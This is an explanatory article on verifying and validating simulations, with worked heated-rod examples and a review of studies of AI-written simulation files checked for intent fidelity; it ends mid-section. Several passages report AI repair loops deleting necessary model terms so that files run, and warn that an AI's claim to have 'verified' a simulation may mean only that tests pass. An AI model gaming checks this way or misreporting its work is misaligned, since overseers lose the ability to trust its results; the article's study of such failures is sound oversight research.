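# Verification and validation of simulation models, and what carries over to simulations written by AI

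## Verification, validation and simulations written by AI

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a real system will behave from a mathematical description of it. Engineers rely on simulations most when they cannot test the real system. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) mentions the failure of a full-scale nuclear containment building and the spread of fire through a high-rise office block. To decide whether to trust a simulation, computational scientists use both verification and validation. *Verification* means showing that the program solves its stated equations correctly and accurately. *Validation* means measuring how well the model represents the real system for an intended use.

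Specialists developed verification and validation for programs that people wrote, often for many users over many years. Language models now also write simulations from requests in ordinary English, and an *overseer* (a person or another system) then has to decide whether to accept the result. How much the old checks help with that decision depends on what each one establishes.

### From a question to a number

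An aluminium rod half a metre long is at 20 °C throughout. Someone presses one end against a block at 100 °C and keeps the other end at 20 °C. How long does the middle take to reach 50 °C?

The modeller starts by deciding what to ignore. They might assume that heat flows only along the rod, that none escapes through the sides, and that the metal conducts equally well hot or cold. These decisions make up the *conceptual model*, and the errors introduced at this stage are missing or mistaken physics. A bare rod in a draughty room does lose heat through its sides, and a program that implements this model correctly will still omit that loss.

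Next the modeller writes the assumptions down as a differential equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

T is temperature, t is time, x is the position along the rod, and α is the thermal diffusivity, a property of the metal (roughly 0.0001 m²/s for aluminium). According to the equation, a point warms up when it is cooler than the average of its surroundings, and a larger α makes it warm faster. The equation also needs a starting temperature and a condition at each end. This step can introduce a wrong parameter or end condition. Most problems worth simulating have no exact solution, but this rod is simple enough to have one, an infinite series, which puts the middle at 50 °C after 412.34 seconds.

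A computer cannot handle infinitely many points, so the modeller cuts the rod into cells of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and replaces the equation with arithmetic that updates the temperature at each grid point i from its neighbours:

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + (α Δt / Δx²) · (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)

This is *discretisation*, and discretisation error comes with it, because the arithmetic only approximates the equation. With four cells, and time steps too short to matter, the formula gives 419.96 seconds. Eight cells give 414.35 and sixteen give 412.85. The error shrinks from 7.62 seconds to 2.01 to 0.51, by a factor of about four each time the cells halve in width. Numerical analysts express this as an *order of accuracy*, the power p in the rule that error shrinks in proportion to Δx to the power p. Here p is 2. (The formula also has a breaking point. If αΔt/Δx² goes above one half, the temperatures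 can start to oscillate and then explode; with cells a centimetre wide, that limits the time step to half a second. This failure is at least a loud one.)

Turning the formula into a program can then introduce coding mistakes. For example, an array index that is off by one can make the rod one cell too long, which nobody would notice on a plot. Running the program adds more error. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, lists discretisation error, round-off in the computer's arithmetic, iterations that have not fully converged, and scatter from random sampling. The rod program has only discretisation and round-off error, but a big turbulent-flow calculation could have all four.

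Finally, someone reads "412 seconds" as a prediction about a rod on a bench. The possible error here is misinterpretation, such as applying the number to a rod that makes poor contact with its hot block.

If the modeller insulates the far end instead of keeping it at 20 °C, the middle reaches 50 °C after 386 seconds. The program runs to the end and draws a smooth rising curve, but the answer is six per cent off. This is a *silent failure*, in which a simulation runs without error and gives a plausible but wrong result. If the calculation continued, the middle would climb towards 100 °C instead of levelling off at 60 °C, but only someone who knew to expect 60 °C would find that odd.

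### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, gives the definitions that most engineers remember, and credits them to the software engineer Barry Boehm and the fluid dynamicist Frederick Blottner. Verification is "solving the equations right", and validation is "solving the right equations". For the rod, verification means showing that the program's answer approaches 412.34 as the cells shrink, which can be done without measuring a real rod. Validation means comparing that answer with a thermometer reading from an actual rod.

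Verification has two parts, which people often confuse. *Code verification* tests whether the program contains any mistake that keeps it from converging to the exact solution at the expected rate. The sequence of 4, 8 and 16 cells above is a small code verification, which works because the exact answer is available for comparison. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in a particular run whose exact answer is unknown. Roache complained that users of commercial software expect a "really good code" to spare them solution verification, but even a program without mistakes can produce large numerical errors. The four-cell run came from such a program and was still off by nearly eight seconds.

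Oberkampf and Trucano treat verification as the first step of validation, because several errors can cancel and make a result look validated. Suppose that heat leaking from the sides slows the real rod's warming, so that the thermometer reads 50 °C after 420 seconds. The four-cell run also gives 420 seconds, but only because the error from leaving out the leak happens to cancel the error from a grid that is far too coarse. Anyone who compared that run with the experiment would declare a success, and would then be puzzled when a finer grid made the agreement worse.

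An engineer who refines the grid and gets 412 seconds, when the measurement is 420, can remove the difference by lowering α by about two per cent. Adjusting a model's parameters to fit data is called *calibration*. It is a legitimate practice, and turbulence models, for instance, contain coefficients that modellers have to fit. But the adjusted program matches the measurement because somebody made it match, so that measurement can no longer count as validation. Here the false value of α also hides the leak, which a longer rod would probably expose. Roache observes that "tuning", another word for calibration, sounds faintly pejorative, which it deserves when every new data set requires retuning. ASME excludes calibrated results from its definition of *prediction*, which is an output for which the corresponding measurements either were not used in developing the model or do not exist.

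Roache adds that, strictly speaking, people can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations made with a code, not the code itself. The rod program might be excellent for aluminium at these temperatures but useless for a rod hot enough to glow.

In the insulated-end example, the program has the wrong end condition but solves its equations correctly, so it would pass any code verification. The older literature gives this case little separate attention, presumably because the person who chose the equations usually wrote the program or worked closely with the person who did. When an AI system writes the program from a paragraph of English, its equations can differ from those the user intended without anyone noticing that a choice was made. Below, *intent fidelity* means whether the equations, conditions and parameters in the program are those the user asked for.

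### How the vocabulary settled

Before 1970, writers used "verification" and "validation" more or less at random. In *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent and Balci (2017) point to a well-known 1967 article that has "Verification" in its title but discusses validation methods throughout. They think a 1968 paper by Fishman and Kiviat was perhaps the first to define both terms clearly. Oberkampf and Trucano instead credit the first definitions to a Society for Computer Simulation committee led by Stewart Schlesinger.

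*Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger et al., 1979), the committee's two-page glossary, is still the clearest account of the subject. It has three elements: reality, the conceptual model, and the computerized model (the working program). Verification compares the program with the conceptual model, "within specified limits of accuracy". Validation compares the program with reality, within a stated domain and to an accuracy that suits the application. The committee proposed the word *qualification* for comparing the conceptual model with reality, but it never caught on as widely as the other two terms.

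Software engineering defines the two terms differently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defined verification as checking that the products of one development phase meet the requirements from the phase before, and validation as testing that a program complies with specific requirements. Oberkampf and Trucano object that these definitions have no content until someone supplies the requirements, and that the definition of verification doesn't require accuracy. They also expected the confusion to last, because the software meaning is more common, and ASME still warns students that systems engineers mean something distinctly different by the two words. The warning is newly relevant to coding assistants, which are trained on software of every kind. When one reports that it has "verified" a simulation, that may mean only that the tests pass.

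The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) took its definition of validation word for word from the US Defense Department's modelling office. The institute expanded the definition of verification to include the accuracy of the numerical solution, which the Defense Department's war-gamers had little reason to worry about. Mechanical engineers followed in 2006 with a guide for solid mechanics. It defines verification as determining that a computational model accurately represents "the underlying mathematical model and its solution", as quoted in SimTK's *Glossary and Definitions*, a biomechanics reference.

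That single guide has since grown into a family of standards for fields from medical devices to nuclear power (ASME, 2026). According to the trade magazine Machine Design, different industries kept using the terms inconsistently, so ASME published a standard that covers only vocabulary, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). It is free, and the next edition is due in 2027.

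Researchers still disagree about whether code verification can be finished. Roache holds that it can. Oberkampf and Trucano read the aerospace definitions as describing a process with no clear end point, which stops when the budget runs out or the result is good enough for the intended use. This disagreement makes little practical difference for a program that thousands of people will run. It matters more when an AI system has just written a program that somebody will use once, because nobody will start verifying such a program if the process has no end.

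### What AI systems write

In computational mechanics, the most active area so far is writing input files for existing solvers. OpenFOAM, an open-source package for computational fluid dynamics (CFD, the simulation of flowing liquids and gases), stores each problem as a folder of plain text files that set the mesh, fluid properties, boundary conditions and numerical schemes. According to *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), language models have advanced fastest here partly because they can generate, inspect and correct such files.

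The systems differ mostly in how much training they receive beforehand and how they recover from failure. According to the review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), AutoCFD's developers further trained a small open model on 28,716 pairs of plain-language requests and OpenFOAM configurations, and reported success at the first attempt in 82.6% of cases. In *AutoFOAM*, Neelan and Seshaditya (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only 252 prompts, covering seven OpenFOAM solvers and thirteen mesh templates. They rely on a loop in which the agent writes a case, runs it, scores it and tries again.

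Similar work exists in other fields. *PHITSBench* (2026) is a benchmark for input files to the radiation-transport code PHITS. It cites a multi-agent system for MOOSE (Idaho National Laboratory's framework for coupled physics, such as heat and stress in reactor fuel) and related work on molecular dynamics and computer networks.

When an AI writes an input file for an existing solver, the solver's years of testing carry over, but the setup of the user's problem is untested. Roache insists that a model includes the geometry, boundary conditions and initial conditions as well as the code, and errors in these can make the results wrong even when the solver is correct. In OpenFOAM, the insulated rod end would be a line or two in a boundary file. A repair loop may not find it, because it produces no error message. In the tests of *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026),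 agents coped better with faults that error messages made easy to identify, such as missing files and bad syntax.

AI systems also write solvers from scratch. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, describes physics students who give an agent such as Claude Code a description of a problem and receive a program, its output and its plots. No verification carries over from an existing solver, because the discretisation, the code and the problem set-up are all new. Errors can enter at every step from question to prediction. Other systems fall between these two cases and alter the physics inside an existing solver. The same review of language models for differential equations describes one, AI CFD Scientist, which changes the model, runs the simulation and inspects the resulting images.

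Some models are assembled from ready-made parts, such as pumps, pipes and valves, or the stocks and flows of a business model, rather than written line by line. Each part may have a good track record even though the assembled model has none. The closest well-documented AI work concerns models of organisations and populations. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, review studies in which language models turn text into agent-based models (which simulate many interacting individuals) and system-dynamics models (which track feedback between aggregate quantities). They note that in system dynamics, one description can lead to several valid models. An overseer therefore cannot simply compare the result with a single right answer.

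### A population of one

Engelhardt raises an objection to his own argument that simulations written by AI need more checking than ordinary software. Physicists have trusted black boxes for decades. They don't read the source code of a library's Fourier transform before calling it, and Engelhardt agrees that they shouldn't.

He replies that opacity was never the problem. A library routine is opaque too, but it rests on published algorithms, decades of testing and many users whose combined experience would have exposed any systematic error. An AI-written simulation is "an artifact with a population of one". The process that produced it is partly random, and users cannot see the pattern in what it does well and badly. The simulation's failures look like successes, because a plot of a wrong trajectory looks as good as a plot of a right one. One user therefore has to do, for each program, the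 checking that a whole community once shared. Users need only glance at a calculator's sum and check how they are calling a library routine, but they need to check everything in a one-off simulation.

Engelhardt concludes from this that "delegation is safe exactly where the delegator retains the ability to validate the outputs". People can safely let an AI system build them a to-do list app because they can tell whether it works just by using it, which they can't do with a physics simulation.

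Engelhardt makes this argument as a teacher and acknowledges the lack of controlled studies of students who work this way. The argument seems basically right, but it gives a bit too much weight to popularity. Roache accepts that wide use builds confidence but denies that it is any part of verification. He had reason to, because tests on a commercial groundwater program revealed the kind of error that users are not very good at noticing. It was in a single corner cell, but it reduced the accuracy of the whole solution from second order to first.

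People can also come to trust a program's mathematics quickly, even if it has no users. The method Roache recommends for code verification was first used on Fortran that a symbolic-algebra system had generated, by what he calls artificial intelligence methods. One program had about 1,800 dense lines, which no one could check by reading. He and his colleagues treated it as a black box, compared its results with a known solution as they refined the grid, and satisfied themselves that it was correct. The lack of a history of use therefore hinders code verification less than Engelhardt's argument might suggest. It matters more for intent fidelity and validation, which a convergence test cannot assess and where a community of users would at least have argued about the boundary conditions.

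Some people expect AI systems to become so reliable that checking their work will be a mere formality. Engelhardt answers that reliability is a track record, and that a one-off program has none until its user supplies it. This is slightly hasty, because he bases trust in libraries on the reliability of the process that produced them. By that standard, an AI system's long, measured record could justify some trust in the next program it writes. But he also asks, "reliable at what?" A developer who had checked ten thousand rod problems against the exact series could fairly claim something about the next rod, but rather little about a heat exchanger.

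## Checking that the program encodes the intended model

Code verification doesn't test whether a program's equations are the intended ones, so an overseer has to check that separately. This can be awkward when an AI wrote the simulation, because the equations may exist only in the program.

Running the program isn't enough to show that it encodes the intended model. Suppose an AI system leaves the time derivative out of the heated-rod model. The remaining equation, ∂²T/∂x² = 0, has a straight-line solution from 100 °C at one end to 20 °C at the other. A solver finds it immediately, and 60 °C in the middle looks right because the middle of the real rod eventually settles there. But the user asked how long the middle takes to reach 50 °C, which the program can't calculate without the time derivative.

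A solver reports convergence when its solution satisfies the equations in the program to within some tolerance, so convergence doesn't show that those equations are the intended ones. Leaving out a term often makes the equations easier to satisfy, and a program with a missing term may well converge faster than the correct program.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such failures in MOOSE, a framework for coupled physics, all from simulations that converged without error. In one, a language model was asked to simulate a solid body with an internal heat source and left out the source. Another request specified convective cooling, in which heat leaves a surface at a rate that depends on how much hotter the surface is than its surroundings. The language model instead fixed the surface at the temperature of the surroundings,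 which made the temperatures near it wrong by about 80 degrees. In a third case, it wrote a thermal conductivity of 0.3 instead of the requested 3, and the contour plots still looked plausible. Convergence tests with manufactured solutions, which the next section covers, would not catch these mistakes.

### Reading the equations back out of the file

MOOSE lends itself to a direct check because its input files are close to a parts list for the equations. It uses the finite-element method, which multiplies the heat equation by an arbitrary test function ψ, integrates along the rod, and moves one derivative from T onto ψ:

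∫ ψ (∂T/∂t) dx + ∫ α (∂ψ/∂x)(∂T/∂x) dx − [ψ α ∂T/∂x] between the ends = 0

Numerical analysts call this the *weak form*. A MOOSE user lists objects that each add one piece of it, and never types the whole equation. TimeDerivative adds the first integral, MatDiffusion adds the second, and boundary-condition objects handle the expression in square brackets. (MOOSE calls the objects that add integrals over the interior *kernels*.) If the file contains no condition for one end, the bracketed expression is zero there, so no heat crosses that end. Leaving out a line in MOOSE is therefore enough to produce the insulated end that made the earlier answer six per cent wrong.

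Song and colleagues wrote a verifier that applies this correspondence in reverse. It parses the input file and records whether the calculation is steady or time-dependent. It then looks up each kernel in a table, which the researchers compiled mainly from MOOSE's source code, and records the variable the kernel acts on, the mathematical operation and the coefficient. For the rod, the entries are (T, time derivative, 1) and (T, diffusion, α). The verifier treats boundary conditions, initial conditions and material properties in the same way. It lists any kernel missing from the table as unresolved. The result is a *physics contract*, a structured list of what the file makes MOOSE solve.

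The verifier then compares this contract with a reference contract, entry by entry. One file may call the temperature T and another u, so it first matches variables that have the same operations acting on them, using their boundary conditions to break ties. It doesn't run the solver or use a language model to judge the result.

The table counts some differently named kernels as equivalent. For example, it treats Diffusion and HeatConduction as both diffusion, so that the verifier doesn't raise an alarm when two experts prefer different names. But the plain Diffusion kernel contains no conductivity, so if a program uses it for a metal with a conductivity of 50, the comparison of terms won't show a difference. On the whole, though, the parsing seems sound. Song and colleagues report that the verifier accepted all 962 rewrites of expert files that left the physics unchanged. It flagged 1,286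 of 1,313 alterations that changed the physics, and accepted none of the other 27.

### A score for the differences

The *Intent Fidelity Score* condenses the comparison into one number. Each item in the reference contract produces at least one checkpoint, each checkpoint has a weight, and

Intent Fidelity Score = 1 − (weight of failed checkpoints ÷ weight of all checkpoints)

A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, because it changes the type of equation. A wrong main operator has a weight of 3, the wrong type of boundary condition 2, a wrong value 1 and a missing source 0.7. Song and colleagues set these weights by expert judgement and call them engineering choices. Here is how three mistakes would score on a simplified list of checkpoints for the rod:

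| Checkpoint | Weight | Far end insulated | Time derivative missing | Diffusivity ten times too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time derivative | 4 | pass | fail | pass |
| Diffusion term | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Near end has a fixed temperature | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Far end has a fixed temperature | 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Near end is at 100 °C | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Far end is at 20 °C | 1 | fail | pass | pass |
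| Rod starts at 20 °C | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Diffusivity is 0.0001 m²/s | 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| **Score** | 15 | 1 − 3/15 = 0.80 | 1 − 4/15 = 0.73 | 1 − 1/15 = 0.93 |

The researchers treat a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85. The files with the insulated end and the missing time derivative score below that. The file with the wrong diffusivity passes, although its rod warms ten times more slowly and the middle reaches 50 °C after 4,123 seconds instead of 412. Sources have a low weight, so a file for a steadily heated bar between two fixed temperatures would score 0.93 by the same method even if it left out the heat source. An overseer should therefore read the list of failed checkpoints, which would include the missing source, rather than rely on the score.

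### Results on 220 requests

Song and colleagues tested language models on MooseBench, their collection of 220 simulation requests, each with an expert's input file. The requests cover seven families of physics. Nearly half concern steady or time-dependent heat conduction. The rest concern heat and fluid moving through porous rock (with and without the rock deforming), elasticity, plasticity, and phase-field models, which track the boundaries between phases of a material. One of the harder requests, whose equations have ten terms, describes reactions in a tube that turn substance A into B and B into C.

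The requests don't use MOOSE's own vocabulary, but they state every boundary condition, initial condition and material value. Real users are rarely that thorough, so the results probably overstate how well the language models would do in practice.

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all with the same fixed routine to fill in technical details such as default output settings. When the models had only execution feedback to guide repairs, 39 to 40% of all cases ran but scored below 0.85. GPT-5.4 got 82% of its cases to run this way, and nearly half of those fell below that threshold. When the models instead received a list of mismatches in the equations, the share of all cases that ran but scored too low dropped to about 28 to 31%, so more than a quarter of the requests still produced a program that ran but encoded the wrong physics.

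Repair guided by execution tends to go wrong by deleting necessary parts of the model. One elasticity file referred to a material property that it never defined. Asked to fix any problems, the language model removed the stress terms that needed the property. The new file parsed but contained no physics, and its score fell from 0.61 to zero. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe the same problem with GEOS, which simulates underground fluids and rock. Their system regenerated an input file to remove warnings about an event, and removed the event too. The event drove the solver, so the simulator exited without taking a single time step.

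An experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash shows how misleading the success rate can be. With access to MOOSE's documentation, DeepSeek got 42% of cases to run. A round of repair from error logs, together with the routine for technical details, raised that to 74%. But only about a third of the added cases were faithful simulations. The rest ran with the wrong physics, so the success rate no longer showed that they had failed.

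There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Song and colleagues defined running leniently, counting a file if MOOSE began to solve before the first error or went two seconds without one. They also graded the repairs with the same kind of checkpoints that had guided them, which favours feedback on the equations.

Among files that language models wrote in a single attempt and that ran to completion, 39 to 56% violated the expert reference. The researchers also compared solutions directly on a subset of 98 cases. Of the 63 comparable outputs that violated the reference, 56 gave a solution more than 1% away from the correct one, as did 6 of the 48 outputs that passed every check.

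Newer language models haven't removed the gap either. Of the files from GPT-6 Sol that ran, 68% violated the reference. That doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at physics than its predecessors, since a language model that gets more of the hard cases to run also has more chances to get them wrong.

### Where the reference comes from

In the benchmark, the reference contract comes from an expert's input file. A user who had such a file would not need the AI system. In practice, language models therefore extract the contract from the user's request and write the program from the contract, and the verifier compares the program with the contract.

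This leaves a large gap, because the contract itself can misstate what the user meant. Suppose the user writes "the far end stays at room temperature" and the language model takes this to mean that nothing happens at the far end, so no heat flows through it. The contract and the program then both have an insulated end, so the verifier reports perfect agreement.

Song and colleagues found that feedback based on a language model's own reading of the request can carry errors in that reading into the code. This feedback did worse than having the language model check its own work, and improved only as the errors in the reading were corrected. Having GPT-6 Sol write down its intended specification first did not close the gap. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a contract and then repaired its file, its score for terms rose from 0.75 to 0.91, but its score for coefficients fell from 0.74 to 0.49.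 Part of that drop may be an artefact, because in one worked example with another language model, the verifier marked a diffusivity as wrong after reading the value as text.

Even with a perfect reference, the score doesn't measure mesh quality, solver convergence, discretisation error or agreement with measurements. It can also miss coefficients in material definitions outside the contract. Of 766 imperfect files that the researchers analysed, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these files scored 0.94 on average. The researchers added a second score for such values, but it works only when both files state them in a comparable form.

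The method also depends on software that exposes its equations. The researchers tried it on a small scale with four other frameworks, FEniCS, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito, whose programs contain the equation in recognisable pieces. They say OpenFOAM, where language models have advanced fastest, needs a different approach because its files don't expose the weak form. A solver written from scratch is probably harder still, since its equation is spread over loops and array indices. If an overseer can choose, it makes sense to ask for a simulation in a framework where someone can read the equations from the code.

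### Reviewing the specification

The obvious remedy for a misread request is for a person to read the contract before anyone relies on the program. The rod's contract would have about eight lines, and a physicist who had never used MOOSE could see that "far end: no heat flow" was not what they asked for. They would be much less likely to notice that a boundary-condition block was missing from an input file. (The Judge Agent, an automated reviewer that a later section describes, also relies on a specification file.)

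Taverniers and colleagues found that a simulation can obey the laws of physics and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. Those laws apply whatever the user wanted, so a check based on them can pass even when the simulation is not the one requested. The researchers asked for a simulation that injected carbon dioxide into underground rock at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, and then monitored it without injection until day 3,650. The AI-written input files set the rate at 10 or 5 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The simulation still passed the system's check that the increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected. At 10 kilograms per second until day 3,650, the simulated site would have taken in 12.5 times as much gas as the user intended.

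They also planted seven defects in a simulation of fluid pressure and rock deformation, and switched off the checks that normally examine the input first. Five made the solver abort or failed the physics checks, but two passed. In one of these, the caprock, the layer meant to keep the gas underground, had the permeability of the reservoir below it. That value is plausible for rock in general but wrong for this layer, so only a layer-by-layer comparison with the requested properties could reveal the mistake.

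Taverniers and colleagues check whether the input matches the request as well as checking the physics. They also use ordinary code for much of the writing. The language model extracts the requested parameters, and the code calculates quantities such as initial pressures and well settings. On two flow problems, when the model had access to documentation and examples, all 20 input files were structurally valid, but none of the resulting simulations met the requirements. When ordinary code also corrected the files and built the physical set-up, all 20 did. But the researchers had used the same two problems to develop that code, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle a new kind of request.

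A specification is also more useful when it records where each value came from. A user needs to check a pressure they never mentioned more carefully than one copied from their own text. The GEOS system logs the defaults that its fixed rules supply, with a reason for each, but not the values that the language model made up, which an overseer would most want to see. Taverniers and colleagues propose a record that would trace every value to the request, a retrieved example, a rule, a simulator default or the language model's inference.

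### Simulations without differential equations

The intended model of a factory is often a set of rules, with no differential equations to reconstruct. In a *discrete-event simulation*, the clock jumps from one event to the next (a part arrives, a machine finishes, an operator goes on a break), and the rules determine what each event triggers. A program can get these rules wrong without any visible sign, just as it can omit a heat source.

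In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave AI agents 18 modelling tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. In one task, the agents had to model four machines in a row, with room for three parts between each machine and the next, and report the throughput and the share of time each machine was busy. The agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked in SimuLean, a simulator the researchers designed for AI systems to use. A separate program ran each finished model 100 times and compared it with a reference model the researchers had built. Throughput and busy time had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.

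Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, 6 ran into a limit on the amount of text the agent could process, and the other 30 failed silently. SimuLean's gate builds each model and runs it briefly to check for errors, stalls and deadlocks. It rejected none of the 216 attempts it checked. The researchers then planted 45 defects in correct models, and the gate caught 4, all of them missing connections that brought a closed production line to a standstill. The gate misses wrong routes, units and capacities because a simulated factory still runs with them.

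Half of the 30 failures were the same mistake. The agents stopped two workstations for the operator's break but did not stop the operator. A part that was partly processed when the break began kept its operator, so the simulator counted the break as work and reported the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. The throughput was correct, so a user who checked only throughput would have missed the error.

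Nine more came from a request that included the phrase "demand has doubled" and a starting model that already contained the doubled demand. In all nine attempts, the agent doubled it again. Blaming the agents for this seems a little harsh, and the researchers class the request as ambiguous, but no agent asked what the user meant. In the remaining six, agents confused units of time, invented a priority rule or modelled a forklift's work differently from the request.

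Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote eight checks on how a model behaves to find out what a better gate might catch. One tests whether the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there (Little's law). Together, the checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent failures but also 21 of the 207 valid models, so more than half of the alarms were false.

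The count of 16 overstates how well the checks work, because 15 were the operator mistake, which the researchers already knew about when they wrote the one check that caught it. That check requires that no worker be busy while their station is stopped. The sixteenth was a model in the wrong unit of time, which the checks flagged for an unrelated reason. Little's law fails to detect a misread request for the same reason as the carbon dioxide balance, since a factory with twice the intended demand still obeys the law. The eight checks caught 11 of the 45 planted defects, while comparison with a reference model caught 32.

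A verifier therefore has to compare the rules with the request, and the form of the model affects how easily a person can do that. An agent that uses SimuLean's commands produces a configuration of ready-made parts and a record of how it assembled them. A reviewer can concentrate on the connections and settings, because the developers have already tested how each part behaves. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira argue that this makes review easier than reading new code every time, but they didn't measure whether people find more mistakes that way. The benefit may depend on the size of the model, as some of their configurations for a full workshop had about 400 elements. The commands didn't make the models more accurate. On six of the tasks, the Opus agent produced 18 valid models out of 18 when it wrote ordinary Python, and 15 out of 18 when it used SimuLean.

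The three failures in SimuLean were again the operator mistake. The instructions for the Python version defined busy time as time spent working on a part, which made that mistake very unlikely. This supports reviewing specifications, because one precise definition probably helped more than all the checks on the finished model.

Overseers rarely have a reference model, but they can have an agent build a second model for comparison. The researchers tried something like this with a published, expert-built model of a welding workshop for offshore wind foundations. One agent used a written specification to build three Python models separately. These gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, while the published model gave 4.84. The researchers traced the difference to the published model, which reserved the wrong crane during one operation. After they corrected that model and the specification,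 nine new agent-built models agreed with the corrected model to within 0.4%.

Building a model twice is a good way to find slips, and each Python version costs only about two dollars. It is less good at catching misread requests, because agents tend to misread them in the same way. Nine separate models of the doubled demand would have matched, and so would most of the models with the operator who never took a break. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list the ambiguities in a request before it builds anything. They didn't test this, but it would have given the agents a chance to ask which demand the user meant.

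## Testing a solver with manufactured solutions

A program can contain exactly the equations the user asked for and still solve them badly. The heated rod program was easy to check because the problem has an exact solution. Few problems have one, and those that do tend to be too simple to reveal many mistakes.

The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this problem by starting with the answer. A tester picks a convenient function and works out which problem it solves. The program then solves that problem, and the tester compares the output with the function. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, credits Roache and Steinberg with first proposing the method, together with grid refinement, to verify codes. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, recalls that acceptance was slow, partly because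 the description sounds circular. Many specialists now regard the method as the "gold standard" for verifying programs that solve partial differential equations.

### Working backwards from the answer

Take the equation −u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1, with u = 0 at both ends. It describes the steady temperature of a rod that a source f heats along its length, in units that make the conductivity 1. The test has six steps:

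1. Choose a smooth function, here u = sin(πx). It doesn't have to describe anything a real rod would do.
2. Put the function through the intended equation. The second derivative of sin(πx) is −π² sin(πx), so f = π² sin(πx).
3. Give the program this f as its source term, and take the boundary values from the chosen function (zero at both ends).
4. Run the program on successively finer grids.
5. Subtract the chosen function from each result to get the error e, and calculate the observed order of accuracy from each pair of grids: p = log(e₁/e₂) / log(r). Here e₁ is the error on the coarser grid, e₂ is the error on the finer one, and r is the ratio of their spacings.
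6. Compare p with the order that theory predicts.

The third step needs a program that accepts any source term, and Roy warns that testers may have to modify the code to allow this. When an AI writes the program, it's easiest to ask from the start for one that takes the source term, boundary values and grid spacing as inputs.

The program replaces u″ at each grid point with (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/h², where h is the spacing. Expanding uᵢ₊₁ and uᵢ₋₁ in Taylor series around point i shows that this equals u″ + (h²/12)u⁗ plus smaller terms. Halving h should therefore divide the error by about four, so the theoretical order p is 2.

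The table gives the size of the error in the middle of the rod, for a correct program and for one that uses a conductivity of 1.01 instead of 1. (Anyone can check these figures by hand. The correct program's result in the middle is (πh/2)²/sin²(πh/2), when the right answer is 1, and the faulty program's result is that number divided by 1.01.)

| Spacing | Error, correct program | Observed order | Error, faulty program | Observed order |
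|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0083 | | 0.0017 | |
| 1/20 | 0.0021 | 2.01 | 0.0079 | −2.19 |
| 1/40 | 0.0005 | 2.00 | 0.0094 | −0.26 |
| 1/80 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0098 | −0.06 |

On the coarsest grid, the faulty program looks nearly five times as accurate as the correct one, so testing on that grid alone would be misleading. The coarse grid makes the temperature about 0.8% too high, the extra conductivity makes it about 1% too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. As the grid gets finer, only the grid error shrinks, so the faulty program's total error settles at about 0.0099 and its observed order approaches zero.

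Finding smaller mistakes requires finer grids. If the program used a conductivity of 1.0001, the first three grids would give observed orders of 2.06 and 2.24, which a hurried tester might accept. The fourth grid would give 3.86, which is clearly wrong.

Programs that move forward in time need shorter time steps as well as smaller cells. Roy shows that the formula the first section used for the heated rod is second-order in space but only first-order in time. A tester can halve the cell size and divide the time step by four, so that both errors should shrink by a factor of four. This works for the rod formula, but it can hide a mistake in a program whose time-stepping should be second-order. If the programmer accidentally wrote a first-order method, the error would still shrink by a factor of four and the program would pass. Halving the cell size and the time step together would expose the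 mistake.

### Choosing the function

The function has to exercise every term in the equation. Without a heat source, a straight line from 100 °C to 20 °C is an exact solution for the steady rod, whatever its conductivity, so a test that used it would pass a program with a conductivity of 1.01, or 50. Roy gives a similar example from fluid dynamics, the flow between two parallel plates, one of which slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the viscous diffusion term is zero and the test can't find mistakes in it. Roache says some early claims about the accuracy of commercial flow software were misleading because they relied on problems like this, which don't exercise the terms for the fluid carrying its own momentum.

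Simple polynomials can also be poor manufactured solutions. The function u = x(1 − x) has a fourth derivative of zero, so a correct program reproduces it exactly on every grid and leaves no error from which to calculate an order. Roy recommends sines and exponentials because they are smooth and have non-zero derivatives of every order. Their smoothness also lets the theoretical order show up on fairly coarse grids, so the test takes little computation.

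The terms should also be of similar size, or a large one can hide a mistake in a small one. Veluri, Roy and Luke (2012), in *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes*, demonstrate the method on the time-dependent heat equation with this function:

T = T₀ exp(t/t₀) sin(πx/L)

Here L is the length of the rod, and the tester can choose T₀ and t₀ freely. The function describes a rod that gets exponentially hotter for ever, which is physically absurd but mathematically harmless. Putting it through the equation gives the source term:

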